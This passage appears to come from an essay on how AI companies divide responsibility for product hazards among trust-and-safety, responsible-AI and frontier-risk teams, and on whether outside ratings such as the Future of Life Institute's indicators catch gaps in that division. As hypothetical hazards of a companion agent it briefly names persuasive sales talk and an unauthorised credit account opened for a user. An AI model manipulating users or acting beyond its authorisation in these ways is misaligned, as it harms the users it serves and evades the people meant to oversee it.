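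The head also has to divide one budget. Suppose it pays for three thorough studies before launch. The chemical orders would probably get one because the possible harm is severe, and the fake shop and the credit account would be strong candidates because engineers can reproduce them in an afternoon. Studying emotional dependence takes weeks and gives uncertain results, so it might have to wait. Merging could then close three gaps but weaken the review of the one hazard that previously had a clear owner.

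The coordinated design handles the chemical orders best. The frontier-risk team knows which combinations are dangerous but doesn't monitor purchases. Trust-and-safety staff do, but not all of them should see the list of dangerous combinations. The frontier-risk team could build a filter that checks each user's orders together and sends suspicious ones to a few investigators cleared to see the details. A merged department could build the same filter, but it would have to restrict access in the same way, so part of it would still have to be separate.

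The weak point is the default owner. A junior project manager with no budget and no power to block the launch could do little about the persuasive sales talk or the credit account. The hazard of a violent partner could also be mishandled, because responsibility for it passes to trust-and-safety staff at launch, and they need to know what the earlier reviewers left unresolved.

These results depend on the rules of the example. If the responsible-AI team covered every effect on users, intended or not, the company could close two of the three gaps without reorganising. Even a design with a default owner can't assign an unforeseen hazard until an employee, a user or a monitor detects it, so a company also needs an easy way for people to report anything that doesn't fit a category.

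### Would an outside rating notice the difference?

Published ratings mostly assess what companies promise to do about extreme risks. For its 2025 indicator on identifying risks, the Future of Life Institute compared the frontier policies of eight developers with the EU's code of practice. It looked at how each company classified known risks, searched for unknown ones, and worked out how a risk could lead to harm. The institute found no public framework for three of the companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

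The part about unknown risks comes closest to the companion-agent problem. The institute noted that Anthropic's policy at the time had no specific steps for finding new kinds of risk before release, although its adversarial testing and bug bounties might reveal some. It also noted that Meta planned to hold workshops with experts and design new tests if they identified a new catastrophic risk. But none of this addresses whether a fraud investigator's discovery would reach the people who approve a model. Several of the policies have since changed.

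The institute's separate governance indicator is more relevant, because it includes the EU code's rules on who is responsible for each risk. But those rules concern systemic risks, so a company could assign every one of them properly and still have nobody responsible for the unauthorised credit account. The 2025 study that scored companies on their risk tolerance also assessed frontier frameworks.

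Analyses of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have a similar limit. The most detailed one discussed earlier, by thezvi, examined whether OpenAI was right to drop persuasion from the framework. That helps in judging what the framework should cover, but not whether the teams that took over persuasion talk to one another. METR has investigated actual events at OpenAI, but its assignment didn't include how staff handled the warnings.

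None of these assessments tests coordination between the reviews. Two companies could therefore publish the same frontier policy and get the same rating, even if one company's companion agent had three hazards that no team was responsible for and the other's had none.

An assessor could test a company's division of responsibility directly by listing ten hazards in a product that is about to launch, including a few that don't fit any team's usual work. The assessor would then ask the trust-and-safety, responsible-AI and frontier-risk leads separately who owns each hazard and who could stop the launch because of it. If their answers differed for any hazard, the assessor would have found a gap or an overlap in responsibility. The assessor would then trace one real warning from the past year through emails and meeting notes to see who received it and what they did.

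The main obstacle to such a test is access to employees. OpenAI limits which employees outside assessors can talk to, and if assessors have to announce each interview, the leads have time to agree on their answers.
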